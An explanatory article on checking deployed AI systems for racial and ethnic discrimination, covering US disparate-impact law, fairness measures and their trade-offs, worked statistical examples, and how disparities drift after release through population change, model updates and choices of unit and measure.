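# Checking deployed AI systems for racial and ethnic discrimination

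## What counts as a discriminatory output and how it is measured

AI systems now help decide who gets a job interview, which patient a clinic calls first and whose face matches a police photograph. They also talk with the public. Checking such a system for racial and ethnic discrimination means comparing how it treats people of different groups. The check can be done on stored data before release, or later on the deployed system. A deployed system is one in real use, including the people and procedures that act on its outputs. For example, a recruiter who never opens the applications that a model marks "do not recommend" is part of the deployed system.

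Much of the vocabulary comes from US employment law, where lawyers and regulators have compared hiring rates between groups since the 1970s. Statisticians and computer scientists later added measures of error.

### Decisions about people, and generated content

Some systems produce a decision or a score about a person. The hiring company pymetrics, for example, screened job applicants by how they played a set of online games. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained the company's records of about 4 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. A model gave each application a score between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 led to a recommendation. These outputs are easy to count because each applicant either got the recommendation or did not. A checker who knows the applicants' race can divide the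 number recommended in each group by the number who applied.

Harm is harder to identify in systems that produce text, images or speech, because these systems often don't accept or reject anyone. A chatbot may give one group's users worse answers, or refuse their requests more often. *Position* (2026), a paper on evaluating generative models, locates bias in the language and refusals of text systems, and in image details the prompt never mentioned, such as clothing, posture, setting and who stands in the foreground.

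*Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) sorts the metrics researchers have used for discrimination by whether they examine a model's internal representations of words, the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, or the finished content. The paper favours examining the finished content, partly because anyone who can use the system can collect it.

A count of generated content needs a basis for comparison, and Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) used the US census in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*. They asked three image generators for portraits of people with a given occupation, home area or surname, with 50 examples of each and 100 images per prompt. Another AI model then labelled the apparent race of each face. Google's Imagen 4 Fast overrepresented faces labelled White more than the other two did, and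 its skin tones were lighter and more uniform. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo differed most from the census overall but produced the widest range of skin tones.

Which generator is more biased depends on what a generator ought to show, a normative question that Mucher and colleagues deliberately leave open. A generator that copied the census exactly would draw mostly White faces for an occupation that is mostly White. Some people would call that accurate and others a stereotype.

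### Disparity, disparate treatment and disparate impact

A disparity is a measured difference between groups in outcomes, errors or quality of service, whatever its cause. Discrimination is narrower, and US law recognises two forms. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of race or ethnicity, such as when a résumé screener marks an applicant down for having a name common among Black Americans. Disparate impact occurs when a rule that does not mention race disadvantages a racial group without adequate justification.

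The founding case on disparate impact is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1971. Duke Power had required employees to have a high school education or pass a general intelligence test. Neither requirement had much to do with job performance, and both disproportionately excluded Black workers. The lower courts found no intentional discrimination, but the Supreme Court read Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US law on employment discrimination, as covering practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". This account comes from the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion that argues federal regulators have applied the doctrine unconstitutionally.

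The same issue arises with AI. The pymetrics games measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed and contained no overt information about race, but Bommasani and colleagues found positions where the models recommended Black or Asian applicants at much lower rates than the most selected group. They did not examine whether playing the games well predicts doing the job well, so their figures cannot show whether the employers had an adequate justification.

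A disparity alone does not show discrimination. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery pointed out that most cannery jobs went to nonwhite workers and most other jobs to White workers. The Supreme Court held that these raw figures were not enough. The workers had to identify the specific hiring practice that caused the gap, since a workforce can become unbalanced through a "myriad of innocent causes". For instance, fewer members of one group may have applied, or fewer may have held a licence the job really requires.

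Congress later changed part of that ruling but kept the demand for a specific cause. As the Office of Legal Counsel sets out the current test, a Title VII claim at trial has three steps:

1. The person complaining shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the person complaining can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative that does less harm.

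A statistical check of an AI system bears mainly on the first step, and usually settles only part of it.

### The measures

Most checks of decisions and scores calculate a few quantities separately for each group. All except the selection rate and the impact ratio need an outcome label, the later fact used to judge a prediction, such as illness, repayment or a new arrest. In the formulas, a true positive (TP) is a person the system flagged who had the outcome, and a false positive (FP) is a person it flagged who did not. A false negative (FN) is a person with the outcome whom the system did not flag, and a true negative (TN) is a person without the outcome whom it did not flag.

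| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | people selected ÷ people assessed | Share of the group that receives the favourable outcome |
| Impact ratio | group's selection rate ÷ highest group's selection rate | 1 means parity with the most selected group |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP ÷ (FP + TN) | Among people without the outcome, the share flagged |
| False negative rate (FNR) | FN ÷ (FN + TP) | Among people with the outcome, the share missed |
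| Positive predictive value (PPV) | TP ÷ (TP + FP) | Among people flagged, the share with the outcome |
| Calibration | people scoring *s* with the outcome ÷ all people scoring *s* | The result should be the same in every group, at every score *s* |

Whether a false positive or a false negative is more harmful depends on how the system is used. A false positive can keep a defendant in jail. For a job applicant, the harmful error is a false negative, where the system rejects someone who would have done the job well. Employers rarely discover these errors because they never see how rejected applicants would have performed.

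*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) uses a stricter version of calibration, which requires the score to be a true probability in each group. For example, about 70% of the people in each group who score 0.7 should have the outcome. Without calibration, a judge or doctor has a reason to treat people with the same score differently by race.

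The impact ratio has a well-known threshold, the four-fifths rule. It goes back to the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, in which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC (1978), and three other federal bodies gave employers a rule of thumb. They would generally regard a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact", their term for a disparity that an employer has to justify. (The EEOC has planned to rescind its interpretive part of the guidelines with effect from January 2027, according to the National Law Review.)

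A gap smaller than the rule's threshold can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer has discouraged one group from applying. A larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers, or if a special recruiting programme has brought in an unusual pool of applicants. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the EEOC allows evidence from a longer period, or from the same procedure used in the same way elsewhere.

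### Why the measures conflict

A fair system generally cannot come out equal on every row of the table. The dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending, shows why. Journalists at ProPublica correctly reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have been labeled high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, replied, also correctly, that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups.

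Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained the conflict with an identity that links these quantities to the base rate *p*, the share of a group that has the outcome:

FPR = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Under the equation, two groups with the same PPV but different base rates cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. In the Florida data behind the dispute, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended. Suppose, for illustration, that high-risk labels are right 60% of the time in both groups and that the tool misses 40% of reoffenders in both. The false positive rate would then be about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for White defendants.

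Kleinberg and colleagues proved that scores can meet three fairness conditions at once only if base rates are equal across groups or prediction is perfect. The conditions are calibration within each group, equal average scores among people who have the outcome, and equal average scores among people who do not. Even meeting all three approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The result applies to human judges as well as algorithms. Almost any real scoring system will therefore look unfair on at least one measure, so somebody has to defend the choice of measure.

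### A worked example

Suppose that a hiring system recommends 600 of 1,000 White applicants and 180 of 400 Black applicants.

- **Selection rates:** 600 ÷ 1,000 = 60%, and 180 ÷ 400 = 45%.
- **Impact ratio:** 0.45 ÷ 0.60 = 0.75, which is below 0.8.
- **Pooled rate:** (600 + 180) ÷ (1,000 + 400) = 0.557.
- **Standard error:** √[0.557 × 0.443 × (1/1,000 + 1/400)] = 0.0294.
- ***z*:** (0.60 − 0.45) ÷ 0.0294 ≈ 5.1.

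The last three lines are a pooled two-sample *z*-test. It starts from the assumption that both groups have the same underlying probability of a recommendation, and the pooled rate is the best estimate of that probability. The standard error is the typical size of the gap that chance would then produce, and *z* is the observed gap divided by the standard error. By convention, a *z* of 1.96 or more in either direction is statistically significant, because chance alone would produce one that large only about one time in twenty, and one of 5.1 or more about once in three million.

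A checker needs both the ratio and the *z*-test, because the ratio measures the size of the gap and the *z*-test measures whether chance could plausibly explain it. With a tenth of the applicants (60 of 100 White and 18 of 40 Black), the rates and the ratio stay the same, but *z* falls to 1.6 and chance becomes a plausible explanation. In a very large pool, even a trivial gap can be statistically significant. The four-fifths threshold is also somewhat arbitrary. Twelve more recommendations for Black applicants in the full pool would raise the ratio to exactly 0.80 and remove the flag, although *z* would still be about 4.1.

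In this example, the system recommended Black applicants at a markedly lower rate, and chance is a very poor explanation if the applications are independent of each other. In practice, they can be dependent. Pymetrics reused a person's game results for up to 330 days, so several applications from one person could count much the same evidence several times.

The example does not show why the gap exists. Suppose exactly 600 of the White applicants would do the job well and the system recommended all of them. If 240 of the Black applicants would also do it well, and the 180 who were recommended were all among them, the system missed 60. Its false negative rate is then 25% for Black applicants and zero for White applicants. But if only those 180 Black applicants would do the job well, the system made no mistakes. The selection rates, the impact ratio and *z* are the same in both cases. The figures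 also do not show whether the system responded to race itself or to something correlated with it, or whether another screening method would have served the employer as well with a smaller gap.

### Who measures, and when

A test before release applies these measures to a fixed set of data. Most fairness research has taken this approach, as Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025) point out in *Algorithmic Fairness*, and it assumes that the people, their behaviour and the data stay roughly the same. Monitoring is repeated or continuous measurement of a system in use, usually by the company that built or uses it. Cano and colleagues define a monitor as a function that takes in outcomes as they arrive and returns a range that contains the true value of the fairness measure with high confidence. An audit is a bounded examination against a stated standard, often by an outsider. New York City, for instance,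 requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools.

Both the provider, which builds or serves the model, and the deployer, which uses it on people, can affect the results. In the hiring data, pymetrics was the provider and the 156 employers were the deployers. Each employer chose at least 50 of its current employees as the examples of success from which the model learned, and decided what to do with the recommendations.

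The two parties can also get quite different results for the same system. Across all its clients, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90, which is not low enough to be flagged. Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, counting it as showing adverse impact only if its ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. After correcting for multiple tests, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of the 772 positions with enough data. About a quarter of all applications from Black applicants went to those positions. Pooling can hide even extreme disparities, since a provider whose models recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses could still report equal selection rates for men and women overall.

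## Why a test before release is not enough

A test on a fixed set of data cannot settle how a system will treat people once it is in use. The argument for testing again after release runs as follows:

1. A test measures one version of a system, on one set of people, at one time.
2. How well the system does its job also depends on who uses it and how, and most tests leave the users out.
3. After release, the people, the model, the setting and the users' habits change.
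4. Any of these changes can widen or narrow a disparity, often without a visible sign in the old result or in the system's output.
5. Anyone who still relies on the result therefore has to measure again.

Most of this applies to any kind of performance, but racial disparities are harder to notice because a change can affect one group much more than another while the average barely moves. A company that tracks only overall accuracy may miss them.

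### The same model with different users

Giving advice depends heavily on the person who asks. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and how urgently to seek care. Some used one of three chatbots, while a control group used whatever they would normally turn to at home. On their own, the chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same chatbots named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group did better than the chatbot users.

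Many of the problems arose in the conversations between people and the models. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts closely, and in 16 of them the person's first message left out part of the information. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Models' scores on medical exam questions about the same conditions predicted users' results poorly. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users gave a right answer.

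The study used models from 2024 and did not compare racial groups. Still, if members of one group tend to describe symptoms differently or volunteer less information, they could get worse advice from a chatbot that does well on a written test.

US school districts are trying out AI tools that comment on pupils' essays. *Marked Pedagogies* (2026) studied how such comments change when the model also receives information about the pupil's identity and needs. A test with anonymous essays cannot show how the tool will respond once a school gives it that information.

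Even with the same user, a model's bias can depend on the form of the request. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models rate pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in Standard American English and one in African American English, on 12 traits. The bias was stronger when the model saw the two versions together. *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025), which tested older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, found bias when the models had to make a decision about a person but not when they summarised a text. So if a recruiter approves a model for summarising CVs and later asks it to rank them, the original test does not cover the ranking.

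The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which more than a hundred experts prepared, similarly found that AI tests in general often fail to predict real-world performance, according to *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*.

### What changes after release

The people a system is used on can change after its release. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warned hospital staff of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. In the first months of the coronavirus pandemic, the mix of patients and symptoms changed so much that alerts rose by 43% and the hospital temporarily switched the model off.

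That failure was hard to miss, but a quieter change in the population can move a racial disparity too. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) works out what happens when the base rate *p* changes in a group but ill patients, and healthy ones, look the same to the model as before. The false positive and false negative rates then stay put. The selection rate moves, because it depends on *p*:

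Selection rate = *p* × (1 − FNR) + (1 − *p*) × FPR

A change in the patient population can make test results out of date even if the model stays the same. Suppose a hospital offers extra care to every patient whom a model flags. In both racial groups, the model misses 20% of the patients who will fall ill and wrongly flags 10% of those who will not. If 30% of each group will fall ill, the hospital selects 31% of each. If the illness rate among Black patients then falls to 15%, the hospital selects 20.5% of them. The impact ratio drops from 1 to 0.66, and the positive predictive value for Black patients drops from 77% to 59%, although the model's error rates are still equal for both groups. The lower selection rate may be right, since fewer Black patients now need the care, but a report that gave the impact ratio as 1 is no longer accurate.

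The link between inputs and outcomes can also change. A house's price may double while its size and address stay the same. Cook County in Illinois, which includes Chicago, revalues homes for property tax every three years and mostly keeps the values fixed in between. It has long valued cheap homes at a larger share of their market price than expensive ones, so owners of cheap homes have paid too much tax relative to others. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) measures this with a slope that would be zero if the county treated cheap and expensive homes alike. In the southern suburbs, the slope moved from −0.46 to −0.38 before the county had revalued any homes, because prices in the cheapest neighbourhoods were rising much faster than elsewhere, which brought them closer to the county's existing values.

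The county then introduced a machine-learning model there in 2023. The model had been trained on data from the boom, but that year prices stalled in the neighbourhoods where they had been rising fastest, so the new values there were too high. In Chicago, where the county had introduced the same system in 2021, it removed about half of the disparity between cheap and expensive homes. An auditor who examined only one of these places would have credited or blamed the model for the effects of the housing market.

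Liu's evidence of drift concerns house prices. The racial result is less precise and comes from the Chicago reform. Among homes of equal price, the reform weakened the link between overvaluation and a neighbourhood's minority share. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) tracked racial gaps directly. Across its test years, the racial gap in approval rates ranged from about 1 to 3 percentage points, and the gap in the share of good borrowers approved ranged from about 1 to 8 points. The gaps shifted most in 2020 and 2021, when employment data had more influence on the predictions. However, the recession in that study was partly simulated.

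Model updates are a third cause of change, and newer versions are not reliably fairer. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) had five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, invent characters, and tracked several kinds of bias, including ethnic bias. Some biases grew as the models became more capable, and biases that had fallen often returned in GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.

A deployer knows about the updates it installs, but the provider can also change the model behind a name without the deployer noticing. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) describes a recent case. On October 8, 2026, Google noted in its changelog that requests for gemini-3.7-flash now went to its successor, gemini-3.8-flash. A company whose software still requested the old model would keep getting answers and would learn of the switch only by reading the changelog. Providers also change how they run a model without replacing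 it. OpenAI states in its documentation that it changes its infrastructure configuration a few times a year, which can alter a model's output. In July 2026, Anthropic brought back Fable 5 with the same underlying model and a new safety filter.

People adapt to systems. Facchini cites research on ride-hailing platforms that had changed what drivers could see about a passenger before accepting a trip. Drivers no longer discriminated at the request stage, as earlier research had found, but they now cancelled on some passengers after accepting them. Monitoring only acceptances would have missed the cancellations. Disparities can also shrink in use. At Barcelona's public employment agency, audited in *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026), the gender gap in shortlisting fell from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022.

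A system's own decisions can change the data that people use to judge and retrain it. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) lists this feedback among the causes of drift in credit, fraud detection and healthcare. Suppose a lender's model wrongly treats applicants from one ethnic group as bad risks. The lender turns them down, so the next version of the model learns from records that leave out most of that group's good borrowers. Meanwhile, the lender's figures on approved loans look fine. No test before release can detect this distortion, because the lender has not yet made the decisions that cause it.

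More data sometimes reduces a disparity. Liu describes Lambrecht and Tucker's study of search advertising, in which certain ads appeared more often after searches for Black names. The algorithm had less data on those names, so it learned more slowly which ads to stop showing. The disparity faded as the data built up, so the result of a single test would have depended on the week someone ran it.

### Ten years of surgical predictions

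Davis and colleagues introduced the term "fairness drift" for disparities that emerge after a model's release. They looked for such disparities in the records of 1,739,666 operations at US Department of Veterans Affairs facilities between 2013 and 2023. They used the 172,345 operations from 2013 to build and first test three models, which estimated a patient's risk of dying, of returning to hospital unexpectedly, and of developing pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. The models followed the design of a risk calculator that American surgeons have used for more than ten years, and they did not use race as an input.

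The researchers then applied two versions of each model to all the later operations and compared Black and White patients every quarter. One version stayed as it was in 2013. The other was corrected whenever a statistical drift detector found that the predicted risks were drifting from the outcomes of patients overall.

In the 2013 test data, the pneumonia model's accuracy was 1.3 percentage points higher for Black patients than for White patients. Over the following years, accuracy fell for both groups, but faster for Black patients, and Davis and colleagues report that the gap between the groups widened (*p* < 0.01 for the trend). The false positive rate also rose for both groups, and more for Black patients.

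The researchers' updating procedure corrected the pneumonia model once in 2014, once in 2016 and twice in 2020. Accuracy improved for both groups, but the gap that had opened between them remained. A likely reason is that each correction adjusted everyone's predicted risk by the same formula, which cannot repair an error that has grown mainly in one group. About four in five patients were White, so their results also dominated the overall figures that triggered the corrections.

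The readmission model's overall performance declined more than that of the other two models, but its racial gaps in accuracy and calibration stayed broadly stable, with or without updates. A drop in overall performance is therefore a poor signal of a growing racial disparity. A hospital that checked for racial disparities only when overall accuracy dropped would have investigated the readmission model first, even though the disparity was growing in the pneumonia model.

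The trend also depended on the measure. Between Black and White patients, the pneumonia model's accuracy gap widened while its calibration gap showed no significant trend. Between men and women, the accuracy gap widened over the decade but the calibration gap narrowed, so monitors using different measures could have reported opposite trends.

Starting accuracy also did not predict which group would lose out. In the pneumonia model, the group with slightly better accuracy in 2013 was the one whose accuracy then fell faster. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* suggests that groups that benefit less from a model at first may be the first to suffer when it declines, which is plausible but does not fit this case.

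Davis and colleagues call their study exploratory, and they ran many comparisons without a formal correction, although they used a stricter threshold (0.01 instead of 0.05). The patients were veterans, 91% of them men, and there were too few people in other racial groups to compare quarter by quarter. No doctor acted on these predictions, so the study is evidence that a model's errors can diverge by race over time, but it provides little evidence about harm to patients. Even so, the result fits the advice in *Role and Use of Race in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models* (Were, Li and colleagues, 2025) that developers should audit health models before deployment and keep monitoring them afterwards.

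### One model name, a year apart

The surgical models did not change, but the conditions around them did. Facchini studied the reverse case, in which the test stayed the same and the provider controlled the model.

In Facchini's test, a language model made decisions for an imaginary investment fund. It read a pitch for a start-up and a short profile of the founder, then decided whether to invest and how many euros. Facchini varied the founder's name, which signalled gender and origin, and the university, which was either elite (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or less prestigious. Each run of a model on one pitch took 5,400 calls, or separate requests to the model. The three rounds of testing, in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, took 248,400 calls in total.

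By the second round, three of the four original models were no longer available. Google and Mistral had retired theirs, and the hosting company Together AI had withdrawn the DeepSeek model from the service that Facchini used. Only OpenAI's gpt-4.1 was still available under the same dated name. Facchini sent it the same prompts as the year before and compared nine effects: an elite university, a female founder, five origins relative to White American, and two university countries relative to the US.

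Taken together, the nine effects had changed (joint test, *F*(9, 35) = 3.29, *p* = 0.005). Chance alone would produce a shift this large about once in 200 tries. The results for origin below are in Cohen's *d*, the difference in average investment divided by the standard deviation of the amounts. A *d* of 0.2 is conventionally considered small, and a positive figure means the model gave that group more than it gave founders with White American names.

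| Origin the name signals | Sept 2025 | Sept 2026 | Oct 2026 | Corrected *p*, change over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Han Chinese | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.07 | 0.79 |
| Kurdish | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| Latinx | 0.09 | −0.01 | −0.10 | 1.00 |
| Roma | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 1.00 |

No contrast, for origin or anything else, was statistically significant after the strictest correction. That correction accounts for Facchini's nine comparisons and treats the 36 founder names, rather than the 5,400 calls, as the sample. There were only six names for each origin, and a result that depends on those six might not hold for others. Someone who treated the calls as the sample would have reported that the advantage for French names had vanished (*p* < 0.001), when treating the names as the sample shows only that the overall pattern was different.

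The October round helps separate real change from noise. For French names, the shift over the year was about four times as large as the shift over the five weeks from September to October 2026. For Han Chinese names, it was about eight times as large. For Latinx and Kurdish names, the two shifts were much closer in size, so the yearly change may be ordinary variation between runs.

The study's main effect concerned elite education, not race. Every model in every round invested more in founders from elite universities, though for gpt-4.1 this advantage fell from a *d* of 0.47 to 0.37. Facchini does not call it unfair, since an investor might have an economic reason to prefer such founders. The six origin groups included no Black names, so the study cannot show whether the models' treatment of Black founders changed. Nobody checked how people or software perceive the names. Facchini worked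 out the theory behind the re-test after collecting the first two rounds of data. The outputs alone cannot show whether OpenAI changed how it ran gpt-4.1 or served a different model under that name.

Facchini also compared each original model with its successor, and the pattern of effects differed in all four pairs. Only the OpenAI pair ran on the same day, so the differences in the other three may reflect the year between runs as well as the new model. In the DeepSeek pair, the elite advantage among funded founders fell from about €30,400 to €9,400, but the gap in who got any money rose from 7 to 33 percentage points. Someone who monitored only investment amounts would have seen a large improvement and missed the wider gap in who got funded.

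How much warning does a deployer get? Facchini collected 43 passages from the documentation, policies and contracts of six companies, including these:

| Company | Stated minimum notice before retiring a model | What happened to a model in the study |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months' notice for gpt-4.1 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months' notice for mistral-large-2411 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Still available |
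| Google | None for stable versions | About 3.5 months' notice for gemini-2.0-flash |
| Together AI (host) | 2 to 3 weeks | Withdrew DeepSeek-V3.1 in May 2026 |

Facchini could compare the stated notice period with the actual notice in two cases, and in both the company gave half the stated period. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason here. None of the contracts guaranteed a stable model, and all of them let the company change or discontinue the service. The notice periods appear only in documentation, which the companies can edit at any time. One person coded all the passages, with help from a language model, and large customers may have negotiated better terms in private. But under the public terms, no provider promises to keep a model for the year during which a New York City employer may rely on a bias audit.

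### The case against constant re-testing

Drift is sometimes small. The racial gaps in the readmission model hardly changed in ten years, and the approval gap in the credit study stayed within about 3 percentage points even in its worst period. In Facchini's data, further tests ruled out a change of 0.2 or more for Latinx and Roma names, though not for the other three origins. Facchini also cites a study by Chen and colleagues that tested an early and a late version of GPT-3.5 for 18 common biases in managers' decisions and found their answers largely consistent.

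Biases can also survive from one generation of models to the next, in which case an old audit is still informative. The advantage for elite founders appeared in all 16 runs of the original pitch, across five providers. *AfriStereo* (2025) tested eleven language models for stereotypes about Africans, and nine showed a significant preference for the stereotyped statement. Models from 2023 and 2024 were at least as biased as those from 2019 to 2022. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) tested seven models on Straattaal, a Dutch street language with roots in several ethnic groups. All seven associated it with names common among people with a migration background, and larger, newer models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so most strongly.

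A deployer can reasonably infer from this that a bias in last year's model is probably still there in some form, and can use the old audit to decide where to look first. The audit is much less useful for questions that depend on the size of the gap, such as whether an impact ratio is above or below 0.8, because the size changed most between Facchini's rounds. A clean result also becomes less reliable over time, since a gap just under the threshold one year may exceed it the next.

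*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that money and privacy both came up as barriers to monitoring at workshops held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Privacy is a particular problem with race because comparing groups means holding or estimating sensitive facts about people who may never have agreed to it. Small groups are hard to monitor even with good data. Davis and colleagues started with 1.7 million operations and still could not follow Asian or Native American patients from quarter to quarter.

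Frequent testing also creates false alarms. A checker who tests a stable system every quarter for ten years, using the usual significance threshold of 0.05, should expect about two "significant" changes by chance (40 × 0.05 = 2). If someone adjusts the model after each alarm, the testing could make the system less stable.

These are good reasons to test less often where little is changing and to focus effort where something has changed. Liu argues for timing audits by market changes instead of at fixed intervals, so that a tax assessor re-checks when prices in different neighbourhoods start to diverge. Facchini wants a new audit whenever a provider announces that it will retire or redirect a model, or whenever technical records show that a different model is answering. Both proposals would avoid much pointless testing of stable systems.

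The answers from gpt-4.1 changed without an announcement, and Facchini found the change only by sending the same prompts again. A deployer whose system runs on someone else's model can do the same fairly cheaply by keeping a fixed set of test cases, recording the exact wording and settings, and rerunning them from time to time, even when the provider has announced nothing. These tests need no data about real customers, but they cannot detect a change in the customers themselves. To detect that, the deployer needs records of real decisions and some way of knowing the race of the people in them.

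## Choosing the decision, the groups and the measure

The same records can show a large racial disparity or none at all, depending on how someone counts. A checker has to make five choices before calculating anything:

1. which decision to examine
2. which unit to use, such as one job, one hospital site, one employer or everything pooled
3. which groups to compare
4. which measure to use, and which outcome label if the measure needs one
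5. which differences between people to adjust for

### The decision

Screening software is usually one step in a longer process. Galdón-Clavell audited the whole process at Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency, using about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy from September 2017 to September 2022. The process has seven stages:

1. An employer sends in a vacancy.
2. The agency gives it to one of its analysts.
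3. The analyst turns the employer's requirements into filters and keywords.
4. The analyst searches for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform.
5. TalentClue returns the profiles that match.
6. The analyst reviews the profiles and draws up a shortlist.
7. The employer receives the shortlist, holds interviews and chooses.

A test of the software alone would cover only stages 4 and 5. Bias can also enter when an employer asks for experience that the job does not need, or when an analyst picks keywords that suit one group's profiles better. Nobody recorded the keywords, the reasons for shortlisting or the people the search left out, and TalentClue's matching method was secret. Galdón-Clavell could measure gaps at several stages but, without this information, could not tell how much the pool of candidates, the platform and the analysts each contributed to them.

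Small gaps can also multiply across stages. If a group's impact ratio is 0.9 at each of three successive stages, every stage passes the four-fifths rule, but the whole process fails it, with a ratio of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73.

In Barcelona, the gap by country of origin was wider among candidates whom the agency forwarded to employers than among those it shortlisted:

| Origin | Shortlisted | Ratio to Spanish rate | Forwarded to employers | Ratio to Spanish rate |
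|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 10.27% | 1 | 0.518% | 1 |
| Other EU countries | 5.80% | 0.565 | 0.200% | 0.386 |
| Outside the EU | 6.48% | 0.631 | 0.077% | 0.149 |

Galdón-Clavell treats these results as indicative only. The records lacked a country of origin in 14.5% of cases and contained nothing about candidates' command of Spanish or Catalan, their work experience or whether Spain recognised their qualifications. The figures for the non-EU group are also inconsistent, because Galdón-Clavell gives its size as 242, and 0.077% of 242 is less than one person. Country of origin is a poor proxy for race, since a Black or Roma candidate from Spain counts as Spanish.

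Selection rates cannot show that a group is missing from the process altogether. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of Barcelona's workforce, but the agency's data included none, possibly because of a flaw in the dataset. Galdón-Clavell noticed this only by comparing the candidates with a labour force survey. A checker can make the same comparison for race wherever official statistics record it.

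### The unit

Suppose a vendor screens applicants for two jobs:

| | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Black rate ÷ White rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 300 of 500 (60%) | 210 of 300 (70%) | 1.17 |
| Job B | 300 of 500 (60%) | 60 of 150 (40%) | 0.67 |
| Pooled | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 270 of 450 (60%) | 1.00 |

The pooled rates are identical, but job B has an impact ratio of 0.67, which is unlikely to be due to chance (*z* = 4.3). The higher rate in job A does not help the Black applicants who wanted job B.

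Pooling can also produce a disparity that doesn't exist within any single job. Suppose a screening tool selects 80% of applicants for job C and 20% for job D, regardless of race. If 500 of 600 White applicants choose job C and 500 of 600 Black applicants choose job D, the pooled selection rates are 70% and 30%, an impact ratio of 0.43. If people chose for themselves where to apply, the screening tool did not cause this gap. But if the same system also suggested jobs to them, the pooled figure may be evidence that it steered Black applicants towards the job with the lower selection rate, which a job-by-job check would miss.

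The pymetrics data contain many positions like job B. The pooled rates put no racial group below the 0.8 threshold, which matched the company's own earlier analysis, but Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact in many individual positions:

| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions tested | Adverse impact, uncorrected | Adverse impact, corrected | Group's applications that went to the positions in the corrected count |
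|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic/Latino | 56.8% | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

The correction is necessary because hundreds of tests will produce some significant results by chance. Bommasani and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which aims to keep false alarms to at most 5% of the significant results on average. It ranks the *p*-values from smallest to largest and sets a limit for each. With 772 tests, the limit is 0.05 ÷ 772 for the smallest, twice that for the second smallest, and so on. The result with the largest *p*-value that falls within its limit counts as significant, as do all results with smaller *p*-values.

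The corrected count is the better guide to how widespread the problem is. The correction removed most of the findings for Hispanic applicants but left more than half of those for Black and Asian applicants. The uncorrected results still matter to an employer with only one position to check, or to a regulator investigating one. A position that drops out after correction may have had too few applicants to give a clear result.

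If Black and Asian applicants to the flagged positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most selected group, 11,513 more applications from Black people and 29,320 more from Asian people would have been recommended. Not all of these recommendations would have led to jobs, because employers made the final choice. The researchers had no data on those choices.

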